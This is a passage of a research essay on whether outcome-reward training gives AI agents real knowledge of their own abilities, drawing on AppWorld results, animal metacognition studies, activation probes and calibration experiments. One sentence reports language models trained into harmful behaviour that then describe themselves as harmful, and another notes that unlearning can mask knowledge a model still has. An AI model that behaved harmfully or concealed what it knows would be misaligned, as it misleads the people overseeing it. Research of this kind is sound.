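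Overconfidence helps because individuals who follow the rule "claim if I am stronger" claim too rarely when the prize is large relative to the penalty for fighting. With a prize of 10 points and a penalty of 1, a fight that an individual has a 30% chance of winning is still worth 10 × 0.3 − 1, or 2 points on average, and sometimes the rival won't fight at all. Overconfident individuals claim more often, which corrects for the rule. An individual with accurate beliefs who also weighed the prize against the penalty could claim just as often. The model therefore shows that selection for results can produce false beliefs when they make up for a poor decision rule, not that false beliefs are better than true ones. An agent repairing a login service has no rival to scare off, but errors in its estimates and its threshold can offset each other in the same way.

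### Behaviours that emerged on AppWorld

A well-documented training run lets us check actual behaviours against these substitutes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated consumer apps, such as email, phone and payments, for a user. One task is to remind the user's roommates about payment requests they have ignored for 30 days or more. The team used only 24 scenarios, with three variants of each, and let the agent exchange up to 40 messages with the apps per attempt. The reward was the fraction of checks that the final result passed, and didn't depend on how the agent reached that result or on any estimate of its chances of success.

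The best agent succeeded on 71.3% of the standard test tasks, compared with 39.2% for the original model. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, their success rates were 45.7% and 21.0%, respectively. Averaged over three training runs, the success rate on the standard tasks was 66.4%.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agent's behaviour on held-out validation tasks before and after training. The last column gives a rule that would be enough to produce each change.

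| Behaviour | Before | After | A sufficient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the agent submits several blocks of code at once | 8% | 1.3% | Run one block, then read the result |
| Documentation lookups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 | Read about a function before calling it |
| Uses of "assume" and related words per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 | Look information up instead of guessing |
| Uses of "dummy" per attempt, usually for a made-up password | 0.18 | 0.029 | Fetch the real password first |
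| Failed calls to an app that the agent never gets to work | 23% | 7.6% | Correct the call and try again |

The two changes in wording concern information about the user. Before training, the agent often assumed that the user's roommates were the same people as the user's friends on the payment app, and so sent reminders to the wrong people. After training, it looked for roommates in the phone's contacts. No error message would have revealed the mistake during the attempt, so the agent couldn't rely on trial and error, but a habit of looking things up was enough to avoid it. Use of "assume" fell about 30-fold on the validation tasks, but only from an average of 1.94 to 1.54 uses per attempt on the training tasks.

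Reading documentation is more closely tied to self-knowledge. With 457 functions and 1,470 parameters, the agent could save time by looking up only the functions it didn't know, which would require recognizing the gaps in its own knowledge. But looking up every function also works if lookups are quick, and a higher total number of lookups could come from either strategy. Chen and colleagues describe the trained agent as consulting documentation more consistently, which fits looking everything up slightly better.

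The best number of code blocks to submit at once depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, because a mistake in the first block can spoil the rest. During training, the share of turns that ended in an execution error fell from 23% to 8.2%. Other things being equal, an agent that tracked its own reliability would have become more willing to submit several blocks together, but this agent became much less likely to do so. A simple habit would produce the same result, though this isn't strong evidence against a self-model, because working one block at a time probably caused some of the fall in errors.

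Persistence after a failed call looks most like a judgment of ability. Before training, when the agent failed to open the phone app because it had left out an access token, it would conclude that it couldn't use the app and move on. After training, it usually fixed the problem. However, the measure counts the agent as giving up whenever it never successfully calls a function that had failed, even if it sensibly switched to a different one. More importantly, AppWorld has no unsolvable tasks. When the team sampled the original model repeatedly, it eventually completed 87 of the 90 available training tasks. An agent that always persists would therefore earn as much reward as one that persists only when it can succeed, so training can't teach the difference.

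The trained agent also had little reason to learn which approach suited it best. It succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at one task using four distinct strategies, and if they all work, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks.

The best result also didn't require any part of the training system to forecast success. The algorithm behind it, like GRPO, scored each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Chen and colleagues also tried PPO with a critic that predicted reward from the agent's internal activations, and that agent reached only 50.8%. They report that this version was unstable and needed more tuning, so it wasn't a fair test of forecasting.

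The run is good evidence that outcome reward can greatly improve an agent through changes that simple rules would explain. But the team never asked the agent for success estimates or gave it tasks it would have done better to abandon, so the run isn't evidence that no self-model formed.

### The dispute over animals that decline hard tests

Psychologists have faced the same problem in testing whether animals have metacognition, the ability to monitor and control their own thinking. Animals also learn from reward and can't explain their choices.

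The earliest experiment, in 1995, shows how the effect of a task cue can be mistaken for self-knowledge. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, and could press a third paddle to swap a trial for an easy one. It mostly used the third paddle for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. Hampton points out in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* that the dolphin might have felt uncertain or learned that tones in that range rarely led to food. Under the second explanation, the dolphin was applying a threshold on difficulty, as in the derivation above.

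Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, had tried to rule out such cues. A monkey saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. Picking the right image on the test earned it a favourite food, and picking the wrong one earned it nothing. Declining the test always earned it a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often after longer delays.

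Two features made this design influential. The monkeys chose before the test images appeared, so they couldn't react to the difficulty of the images or to their own hesitation over them. On some trials, Hampton showed no image to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. These trials changed what a monkey had in memory rather than how hard the test looked. In *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, Shea and Heyes take the study to suggest that at least one macaque could predict its own success.

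Jonathon Crystal adapted the design for rats. A rat heard a noise and could either classify it as short or long, earning six food pellets if correct and none if wrong, or decline the test and receive three pellets for certain. These rewards make the test worth taking only if the rat's chance of being right is above 50%. The rats declined more often when the noises were difficult, and on those noises they did worse when they had to take the test than when they chose to. Crystal at first thought this was evidence of metacognition, but a simple model published in 2008 changed his mind, as he recounts in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019).

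In that model, declining always has the same mild appeal because it always earns something. The appeal of each other response depends on how clearly the stimulus points to it, and the animal does whatever appeals most. When the stimulus is ambiguous, neither main response appeals more than declining, so the animal declines. It is therefore more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take, which include the ambiguous ones it would have declined. The model can also cover Hampton's monkeys if it includes a memory trace that fades with time. The monkey declines after a long delay because the trace is weak, and on trials without an image because there is no trace. According to Crystal, this version predicts the monkeys' choices even on the trials without an image.

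In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) showed that a basic reinforcement-learning model learns to avoid the hardest trials, as monkeys had done in an earlier experiment. The monkeys received their rewards and penalties together after several trials, and many researchers had thought that this delay would prevent simple learning of this kind. The experiment is the closest parallel to AI agents, whose outcome reward also arrives after many decisions. Crystal reports that Le Pelley's model also reproduces the main patterns in Hampton's monkeys and the rats. Jozefowiez, in *Metacognition in animals*, likewise describes a model built from familiar learning principles that meets the usual criteria for metacognition in most of these tasks.

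Neither side treated declining hard trials as enough to show metacognition. Researchers also considered whether the behaviour carried over at once to new images or new kinds of test, whether the animal chose to take or decline the test before seeing it, and whether its choices followed changes in its memory when the visible cues stayed the same. Crystal adds a stricter standard, that a result supports metacognition only if an explicit model without metacognition cannot produce it. He argues that such a model only has to show that the behaviour could arise without metacognition, even if it is wrong about how animals learn.

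The dispute continues. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain how apes and some macaques behave. They also cite studies in which monkeys with an impaired prefrontal region still knew the answer but behaved as if they didn't. This is harder to explain with a single fading memory trace, because the same trace would drive both the memory and the judgment about it. Crystal had warned five years earlier that claiming a consensus would not resolve the controversy.

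For AI agents, his standard suggests describing the simplest rule-following agent that would have earned the same reward, then checking whether the trained agent does anything the simple one could not. An agent that looks up every function and retries every failed call would reproduce much of the behaviour that emerged on AppWorld.

### When rules amount to a self-model

The fading-trace model does without metacognition, but the monkey's choice in it still depends on information about the monkey's own state. Another monkey watching the same screen could have a stronger trace, and would then be right to take a test that the first should decline. However, nothing in the model represents that state as the monkey's own. Subias and colleagues describe a related distinction between declarative metacognition, in which an animal has concepts of its own knowledge and beliefs, and procedural metacognition,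 in which something like a feeling of uncertainty guides it.

A defender of the incidental-training view can argue that enough rules add up to self-knowledge. Suppose an agent has learned a separate cutoff for each of 50 kinds of task, and each cutoff fits the agent's record on that kind of task. Anyone who could read the cutoffs would learn what the agent is good and bad at. This information is accurate and the agent uses it to make choices, so the agent has capability self-knowledge for those 50 kinds of task, regardless of how it acquired that knowledge. Someone who holds the heuristic view can accept this, because they claim that the agent needs no self-model.

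The 50 cutoffs are not a self-model, because each is part of how the agent handles one kind of task and none would change if the agent's abilities did. The tally of successes and failures is closer to being one, because it is separate from the description of any task and falls when the agent gets worse. If a single tally shifted all 50 cutoffs together, it would meet the definition of a self-model, though a crude one, and the agent would still only be following a rule. There are many cases between these two, such as an agent with one tally for coding and another for web research.

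On this reading, the two views differ over how much an agent's rules for one kind of task depend on its performance at others. If a developer compressed the model and made it worse at everything, the agent with one shared tally could become more cautious about all 50 kinds of task after a few failures at any of them, while the agent with 50 fixed cutoffs would behave as before.

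## Testing whether an agent is judging itself or the task

Several tests could show whether an agent is judging itself or the task. Each looks for something in the agent's estimates that can't be worked out from the task alone. The weaker tests compare models as they are. The stronger ones change an agent's ability but not the task, for example by compressing the model and checking whether its agent becomes more cautious. The strongest also look at what the agent then chooses to do.

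### Comparing the agent with an outside forecaster

If another model can forecast an agent's successes as well as the agent can, the agent's forecasts may not draw on any special knowledge of itself. Kadavath and colleagues tried a small version of this comparison in 2022, and Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, developed the design that later studies copy. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt, and a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. They then had both models predict the first model's behaviour on new sets of prompts.

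Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

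The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues suggest that they did it by self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the reply it would give and then reads off the second character. This would also explain why the models could not beat a constant guess of the most common answer when the question was about a longer output, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in their story. A model may be able to compute one word internally, but it can't simulate a 70-call repair before making the first call. An advantage in predicting short replies is therefore poor evidence that an agent can forecast its results on long tasks.

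A model that can predict its own answer may still be unable to predict whether that answer is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this second ability. Llama3-70B, trained to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, was right 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. However, Llama answers about 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well as either model. The comparison therefore had little chance of showing whether Llama had an advantage in predicting its own correctness.

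A more informative result from the same paper is that one 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the records of eight models together, forecast each model's correctness better than a copy trained on that model's record alone. The average gain was 0.041 AUROC, even though the total amount of training data was the same. Most of what the forecasters learned must have applied to several models.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, guard against the base-rate problem by scoring each model against a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies. If an edit to the prompt changes a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate but earns no credit. Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind improved the scores of three model families, but comparisons across models suggested that the gains didn't come from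 the models having special access to their own workings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the two-model design with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each model's predictions of its own behaviour were only as accurate as the other model's.

An easier control is to ask the same model about AI agents in general as well as about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact items of nine evaluations and asked how often they would behave in a certain way, then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". The models' answers about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour, and their general answers had an average correlation of 0.28. Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement in knowing which tendencies were their own.

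On the evaluation of capability, though, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could barely improve predictions. Models differed much more on two evaluations of whether agents follow policies. On these, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking about agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), but other models' answers about themselves predicted it about as well. The models also saw only the opening of each task, which makes a long interaction hard for anyone to predict.

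An agent's advantage over an outside predictor can also be misleading. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. A closely related model, such as an earlier version of the agent, would therefore be a fairer comparison than a model from another company. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a model must be more reliable than any outside process that uses no more computation. For the login agent, those processes would include a small program with access to the agent's record on earlier repairs.

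### Looking for the agent's own success rate in its activations

A model that makes poor forecasts may still have the relevant information but fail to report it. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the model's internal activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used activations recorded after a model had read a mathematics problem and before it had written anything. The problems came from a competition for secondary-school students, and each had a difficulty score calculated from students' results.

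One probe predicted this human difficulty. Another predicted the model's own success rate, which the team measured from 50 attempts at each problem, or five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. A third predictor used only the wording of the problem. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predictor put the problems in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one.

| Model | Human difficulty, from activations | Own success rate, from activations | Own success rate, from wording |
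|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probes' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for humans, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer. One likely reason is that with longer reasoning, more of the result depends on what happens after the first word. Measurement may also contribute, because five attempts allow only six possible success rates, and a model that solves most problems leaves few failures to predict. The wording became less informative too, which is consistent with the success rate being harder to predict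 from any source.

The own-success probe nevertheless detected more than human difficulty. It predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did at all three levels of reasoning, which it could not have done if it had only recovered those scores. The correlation between its predictions and human difficulty also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45, while the human-difficulty probe remained almost as accurate as before. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about a kind of difficulty specific to the model.

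"Model-specific" here means different from human difficulty, so the signal could reflect one model or language models in general. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by using either a model's own activations or those of another model that had read the same question to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage on full test sets.

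But the models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A perfect predictor of one model's results on the factual questions would therefore be right about another model's results 80% of the time, without any information about that other model. On factual questions where two models' results differed, a model's own activations predicted its results about 5% better than the other model's activations did, and they were better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics problems where results differed, a model's own activations gave no advantage. The signal that Lugoloobi and colleagues found in mathematics may therefore mostly reflect which problems are hard for language models in general. Repairing software takes both recall and reasoning, so an agent's activations might contain information specific to that agent about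 whether it remembers a library's functions, but none about whether it can debug them.

Even a signal that is specific to one model may not affect that model's behaviour. Researchers train a probe with the right answers as labels, so it can extract information that the model never uses. If a probe could predict after 30 calls that the login agent would fail, but the agent always carried on regardless, the agent would not have capability self-knowledge. Following such probes through training, as one study has done with a single model, has the same limitation.

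The length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning hints at a gap of this kind. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. But it also wrote more on problems it solved less often, so the pattern doesn't show that reasoning length was unrelated to the model's own success rate.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by altering the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for human-labelled difficulty in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. They strengthened and weakened some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. When they made easy problems register as harder in Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's difficulty reading rose from 2.7 to 3.8 and the answers became 14.5% shorter.

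The study's controls weaken this result. In an attempt to lower the reading in Qwen, changing random attention heads moved it further than changing the chosen ones. In Llama, an attempt to raise the reading made answers 267 tokens longer but barely moved it, so something else probably caused the extra length. A similar intervention on a signal for the model's own success would test self-knowledge more directly.

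### Changing the ability while keeping the task fixed

A more direct test changes what the agent can do without changing anything it can observe about the task. Suppose the login agent attempts 100 authentication repairs and 100 database repairs, completes 80 of each, and estimates its chance of success beforehand at 75% on average. Its developer then retrains it, without telling it, to make subtle mistakes in authentication code. Its success rate on the same authentication repairs falls to 20%, while its success rate on database repairs stays at 80%.

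| | Authentication repairs, before → after | Database repairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 80% → 20% | 80% → 80% |
| Estimates from a task heuristic | 75% → 75% | 75% → 75% |
| Estimates from a self-model | 75% → 30% | 75% → 70% |
| Estimates after a general loss of confidence | 75% → 30% | 75% → 30% |

An agent with a task heuristic still estimates a 75% chance of success after retraining, because the code and the instructions look the same, so it goes from 5 points underconfident to 55 points overconfident. In this example, an agent with a self-model lowers its estimates by 45 points on authentication, where it got worse, and by only 5 points on database repairs, where it didn't. The 45-point drop is too small, since the agent's success rate on authentication fell by 60 points. The test includes database repairs because retraining might make an agent less confident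 on every task, and on authentication alone that agent would look exactly like one with a self-model.

Openly removing a tool is a weaker version of the test. If the developer removes the agent's test runner and its instructions no longer list it, the agent should lower its estimates, but so should any other model that reads those instructions, because the missing tool is a task cue. In the notation used earlier, an open removal changes x, what the agent can observe, whereas a hidden deficit changes θ, its ability. The trials on which Hampton's monkeys saw no image worked like a hidden deficit.

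The agent should give its estimate before it attempts the repair, because once it has seen its tests fail, it can lower the estimate from the error messages alone. But immediately after the retraining, a self-model that learns from results would have no new results to learn from, and could fail the test for lack of evidence. A second round can allow for this by letting the agent fail at a few authentication repairs and then asking for its estimate on a different job that needs the same skill. If that estimate falls while its database estimates hold, the agent is carrying information about its own performance from one task to another.

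The nearest thing to this experiment comes from Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, who trained models on factual answers and then checked their judgments of which questions they could answer. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the judgments' AUROC fell in six. In a further experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on one set of trivia questions also made the model worse at others:

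| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used in training | 68.0% → 87.4% | 0.702 → 0.458 |
| Other trivia questions | 67.2% → 54.6% | 0.688 → 0.519 |

The model's judgments clearly didn't keep up with its knowledge. They also didn't behave like a fixed heuristic, because a model still judging by general difficulty should have separated easy questions from hard ones to some extent, and this one was close to guessing. The training may have damaged its ability to make such judgments at all. The effect was smaller in the seven-model comparison, where the same model lost only 0.042 AUROC. When Fu and colleagues then trained the judgments themselves, AUROC rose above its starting value in every model, so estimates can follow a change in ability if developers train them to. These experiments used single questions and ordinary supervised training,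 so they didn't test the effect of outcome reward on long tasks.

Models' predictions of their own behaviour have sometimes adjusted when that behaviour changed, without training on predictions of the new behaviour. After teaching GPT-4o to predict itself, Binder and colleagues retrained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained into harmful behaviour described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after corrective training. Both results concern what a model tends to do rather than how well it does it, and a model that writes faulty patches may have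 no way of telling that they are faulty.

A test that uses a hidden deficit can also produce a false positive. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that a very small change to a model's weights could produce both a new behaviour and accurate descriptions of it, and that adding a single direction to the model's activations reproduced most of the effect. Retraining an agent on bad patches might similarly make it act and talk like a poor programmer without teaching it to monitor its ability in general. Using several unrelated deficits, and raising some abilities while lowering others, would help, because an agent that had only learned to sound incompetent would not become more confident on the tasks it had got better at.

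The developer has to check that the deficit is real. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), training a model to reply "I don't know" about a subject can mask its knowledge without removing it. Methods that scramble the relevant internal features remove knowledge more effectively, but the model then rarely recognizes that the knowledge is missing. Scrambling is the better way to simulate a hidden deficit because it doesn't teach the agent what to say about itself.

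A developer could judge a particular training run by giving the same deficit to the versions of the model from before and after outcome training. If both versions' estimates follow the resulting loss equally well, the training didn't add the ability.

### Looking at choices as well as stated estimates

An agent's actions may not match its stated chances of success. As the example of inflated estimates showed, an agent can overstate every chance and still stop at the right time. After the hidden deficit, one agent might keep saying 75% out of habit but start handing authentication repairs to a colleague, while another might say 30% and still attempt them all. The first agent's handovers would be better evidence of capability self-knowledge than the second agent's lower estimate.

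The invented experiment can include this by letting the agent hand over any repair for 0 points, while a successful repair earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1. Attempting every authentication repair earns an average of 0.6 points per repair before the retraining and loses 0.6 after it. An agent that acts on a self-model would start handing over authentication repairs but keep attempting database repairs, whereas one with a fixed task heuristic would keep attempting both. Without the penalty for failure, both agents should attempt every repair.

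Stated confidence can affect a model's choices without improving them. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) waited until a model had finished reasoning about a question, then inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then either answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open-weight models and two sets of questions, models called for help more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed choices suited the model's ability, meaning that it sought help on questions it got wrong alone or answered directly on questions it got right alone. That is 2 percentage points more than random changes would have achieved.

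The result shows that a sentence about confidence can change what a model does, whether or not the sentence is true. If outcome training made an agent write more doubtful remarks, the agent might ask for help more often without having learned when it needs help. The experimenters supplied the sentences, so the result doesn't show how well these models choose on their own.

An agent's choices about which tasks to take on can also reflect task cues rather than a judgment of its own ability. For example, it might hand over every job with the word "authentication" in it because such jobs went badly in training. Experiments on deployed agents have offered them contracts to accept or decline, and have paired solvable tasks with blocked versions, but no agent can do a blocked task, so declining one doesn't show that an agent is judging itself. The result hardest to explain with task cues would be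 an agent's choices changing after a hidden change in its ability, both when it improves and when it declines, and only on the affected tasks.

The table lists each view's predictions for an agent trained on the outcomes of long tasks. The predictions for the heuristic view assume that the agent has a separate rule for each kind of task, rather than one tally shared across them.

| Test | Incidental-training view | Heuristic view | How the test can mislead |
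|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the agent's forecasts of its success with another model's | The agent does better, most clearly where the two models' results differ | Both do about equally well | Shared difficulty hides an advantage; an outsider too unlike the agent creates one |
| Compare probes for human difficulty and the agent's own success | The agent's activations predict its success better than human difficulty or other models' activations do | They add nothing to difficulty for language models in general | The agent may not use what the probe finds |
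| Remove a tool openly | Estimates fall | Estimates fall | The missing tool is a task cue |
| Train in a hidden deficit and ask before any attempt | Estimates fall on the affected tasks, if the self-model doesn't depend on recent results | Estimates stay at 75% | Retraining can damage the estimates or make the agent gloomier about everything |
| Let the agent fail, then ask about a different job needing the same skill | Estimates fall for the new job too | Estimates change only for the kind of job that failed | The two jobs may share an obvious cue |
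| Offer a way to decline after a hidden deficit | The agent declines the affected tasks and keeps the others | The agent attempts both as before | Declining must be worth more than a likely failure |

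## Measuring self-assessment before and after outcome-only training

Researchers can measure how outcome-only training affects an agent's self-assessment by saving copies of the model during training and comparing how well each copy judges its own abilities. This is easier than training a hidden deficit into the model, but the results can mislead, mainly because the same training also makes the agent succeed more often.

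### What a valid comparison needs

The copies should be checkpoints of one model, meaning its weights at different points in a training run. Comparing a trained model with the wrong starting point can show a change that training didn't cause. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes to predict the human difficulty of programming-contest problems from the activations of many models. The probe's rank correlation with difficulty was 0.67 for OpenHands, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for software work. OpenHands is a variant of Qwen's coding model, and the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 0.66, which makes a gain of 0.01 for OpenHands. Comparing OpenHands with Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model of the same size that scored 0.72, would instead suggest a loss of 0.05.

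Both checkpoints should also attempt the same tasks, which shouldn't include any used in training, and answer the same question about their chances.

An agent's overconfidence can shrink after training even if it has learned nothing about its own abilities, so comparing overconfidence alone is not enough. Suppose an agent gives itself a 77% chance of success on every task, both before and after training. Before training it completes 22% of its tasks, so it is overconfident by 55 points. After training it completes 70%, so it is overconfident by only 7 points, and its Brier score has improved from 0.47 to 0.21. Its AUROC is still 0.5, because it gives the same estimate for the tasks it completes as for the ones it fails.

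Measuring AUROC exposes this agent, but it can be fooled by one that is only slightly more complicated. Suppose a third of the tasks are easy, a third are medium and a third are hard, and the agent has a fixed estimate for each kind:

| Tasks | Estimate, before and after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 30% | 95% |
| Medium | 77% | 22% | 75% |
| Hard | 64% | 14% | 40% |
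| Average | 77% | 22% | 70% |

This agent's overconfidence also falls from 55 points to 7, and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.79, although its estimate for each task is the same as before. The estimates separate successes from failures better because training made success depend more on difficulty. Before training, the agent failed at most easy tasks too, so knowing that a task was easy did little to help predict the result.

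A simple control is to score each checkpoint's estimates against both checkpoints' results. In this example, the old and new estimates both predict the new results with an AUROC of 0.79, so training did not improve the agent's judgment. If the estimates had followed the agent's ability, each checkpoint's estimates would predict its own results better than the other checkpoint's estimates do. Kadavath and colleagues looked for this pattern in two models with different pretraining data, and the test works equally well on two stages of the same model.

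The comparison also requires many tasks. If an agent has a 70% success rate and an AUROC of 0.70, the 95% margin of error on the AUROC is about ±0.07 with 200 tasks and ±0.03 with 1,000, using a standard approximation. With a small test, researchers could easily miss a real improvement or mistake noise for one.

### Difficulty signals during training on mathematics

Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO on 8,890 of the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, saving a copy of the model after every step. The model's success rate on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

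They trained new probes on each copy to predict how difficult problems are for people and for language models. The human labels covered problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and came from the results of people who had attempted them. The language-model labels covered GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and came from models' results on a public leaderboard. Before outcome-only training, the best probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.82 with the human labels and 0.45 with the language-model labels.

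During training, the human-difficulty signal held steady or strengthened, particularly in the model's middle layers. The language-model signal weakened across most early and middle layers, by half in some of them. After removing the overall trend over training, Lugoloobi and Russell found that checkpoints with a stronger human-difficulty signal did better on the test (p < 0.001), while those with a stronger language-model signal did slightly worse (p = 0.022). These p-values are probably too low, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, not independent observations.

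The labels of difficulty for language models came from other models, so the results do not show that the model lost self-knowledge, even though difficulty for language models sounds closer to the model's own difficulty than difficulty for schoolchildren does. A model that learns to solve problems on which the others fail should represent difficulty differently from them, and a signal for its own success rate could have grown stronger at the same time. The two sets of labels also covered different problems. The training problems were more like the AMC problems than like school word problems, so the signals might have diverged because of the subject matter, regardless of who supplied the labels.

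The stronger human-difficulty signal doesn't favour either view very much. It is information about the task, which an agent needs if it applies a cutoff on difficulty, as the heuristic view predicts. An agent with a self-model would also find it useful, because it has to know how hard a task is before it can judge its chances.

In a separate experiment, Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether the model's behaviour responds to this signal by shifting its activations in the direction that the probe associated with easy problems. The model's answers became shorter and more accurate, and it wrote more Python code. On one algebra problem, the unaltered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, while the altered one solved it. They report no comparison with random directions, so a different shift might also have stopped the repetition.

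The study used only one random seed, and its model gave single answers without tools. The researchers did not ask the model to estimate its chances of success. A more direct test would train a probe at every checkpoint to predict the model's own success rate, then check whether the predictions matched that checkpoint's results better than an earlier checkpoint's results. Lugoloobi and colleagues later trained such probes, but only on finished models.

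### Confidence that rises faster than success

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. During training, they tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition, with eight attempts at each problem. The model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Its calibration got worse, with the error rising from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues calculated this error by grouping the answers by confidence. For each group in which confidence was higher than accuracy, they took the gap between the two, then added up these gaps, weighted by group size.

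Higher accuracy can't explain the increase in error, because on its own it would have lowered the error. An agent that kept reporting 88% confidence would have looked better calibrated as its accuracy rose, like the agent that always reported 77%. Ma and colleagues point out that ordinary calibration error can fall trivially in this way, so they also report an error that counts only overconfident answers.

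The variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, a drop in standard deviation from roughly 8 percentage points to 3. The model was approaching a constant estimate of 98%. Its AUROC could have stayed the same, but an agent that asks for help whenever its confidence is below, say, 90% would ask much less often after this training, including on problems it still gets wrong.

Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons why outcome reward should have this effect. One is that the best possible policy puts all its probability on a single correct response, and so becomes certain. But not every optimal policy does this. If two responses are both correct, a policy that writes each half the time earns the same full reward. And a policy that always writes the same response isn't necessarily certain that the response is right.

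Their other argument is that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident answers are right more often. Training that makes correct answers more likely then also makes confident answers more likely, so average confidence rises when it should fall. However, the proof treats the success rate as a fixed target when it works out the direction that would improve calibration. In reality the success rate rises as well, which narrows the gap. If one measures the calibration error as the squared gap between confidence and the success rate, a small step toward higher accuracy changes it in proportion to

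−(confidence − success rate) × (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

For an overconfident model, the error shrinks whenever the second bracket is positive. The bracket must be positive if confidence varies less from answer to answer than correctness does, which is usually the case. At a 50% success rate, correctness (scored 1 or 0) has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.08 for this model's confidence before training. The conflict in the proof is therefore too weak to explain the measured rise in error. More likely, training made the model more confident in its answers overall, including wrong answers to the test problems. The proof doesn't cover this possibility because it applies only if the model's confidence in any given answer never changes.

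The experiment is good evidence that outcome reward doesn't improve calibration by default and can make it worse. It is weaker evidence against the incidental-training view, which concerns choices made during a long task. Qwen3-8B had to answer every problem and got no extra reward for estimating its chances of success accurately, so this training gave it no incentive to do so.

### Whether the update depends on what the agent believed

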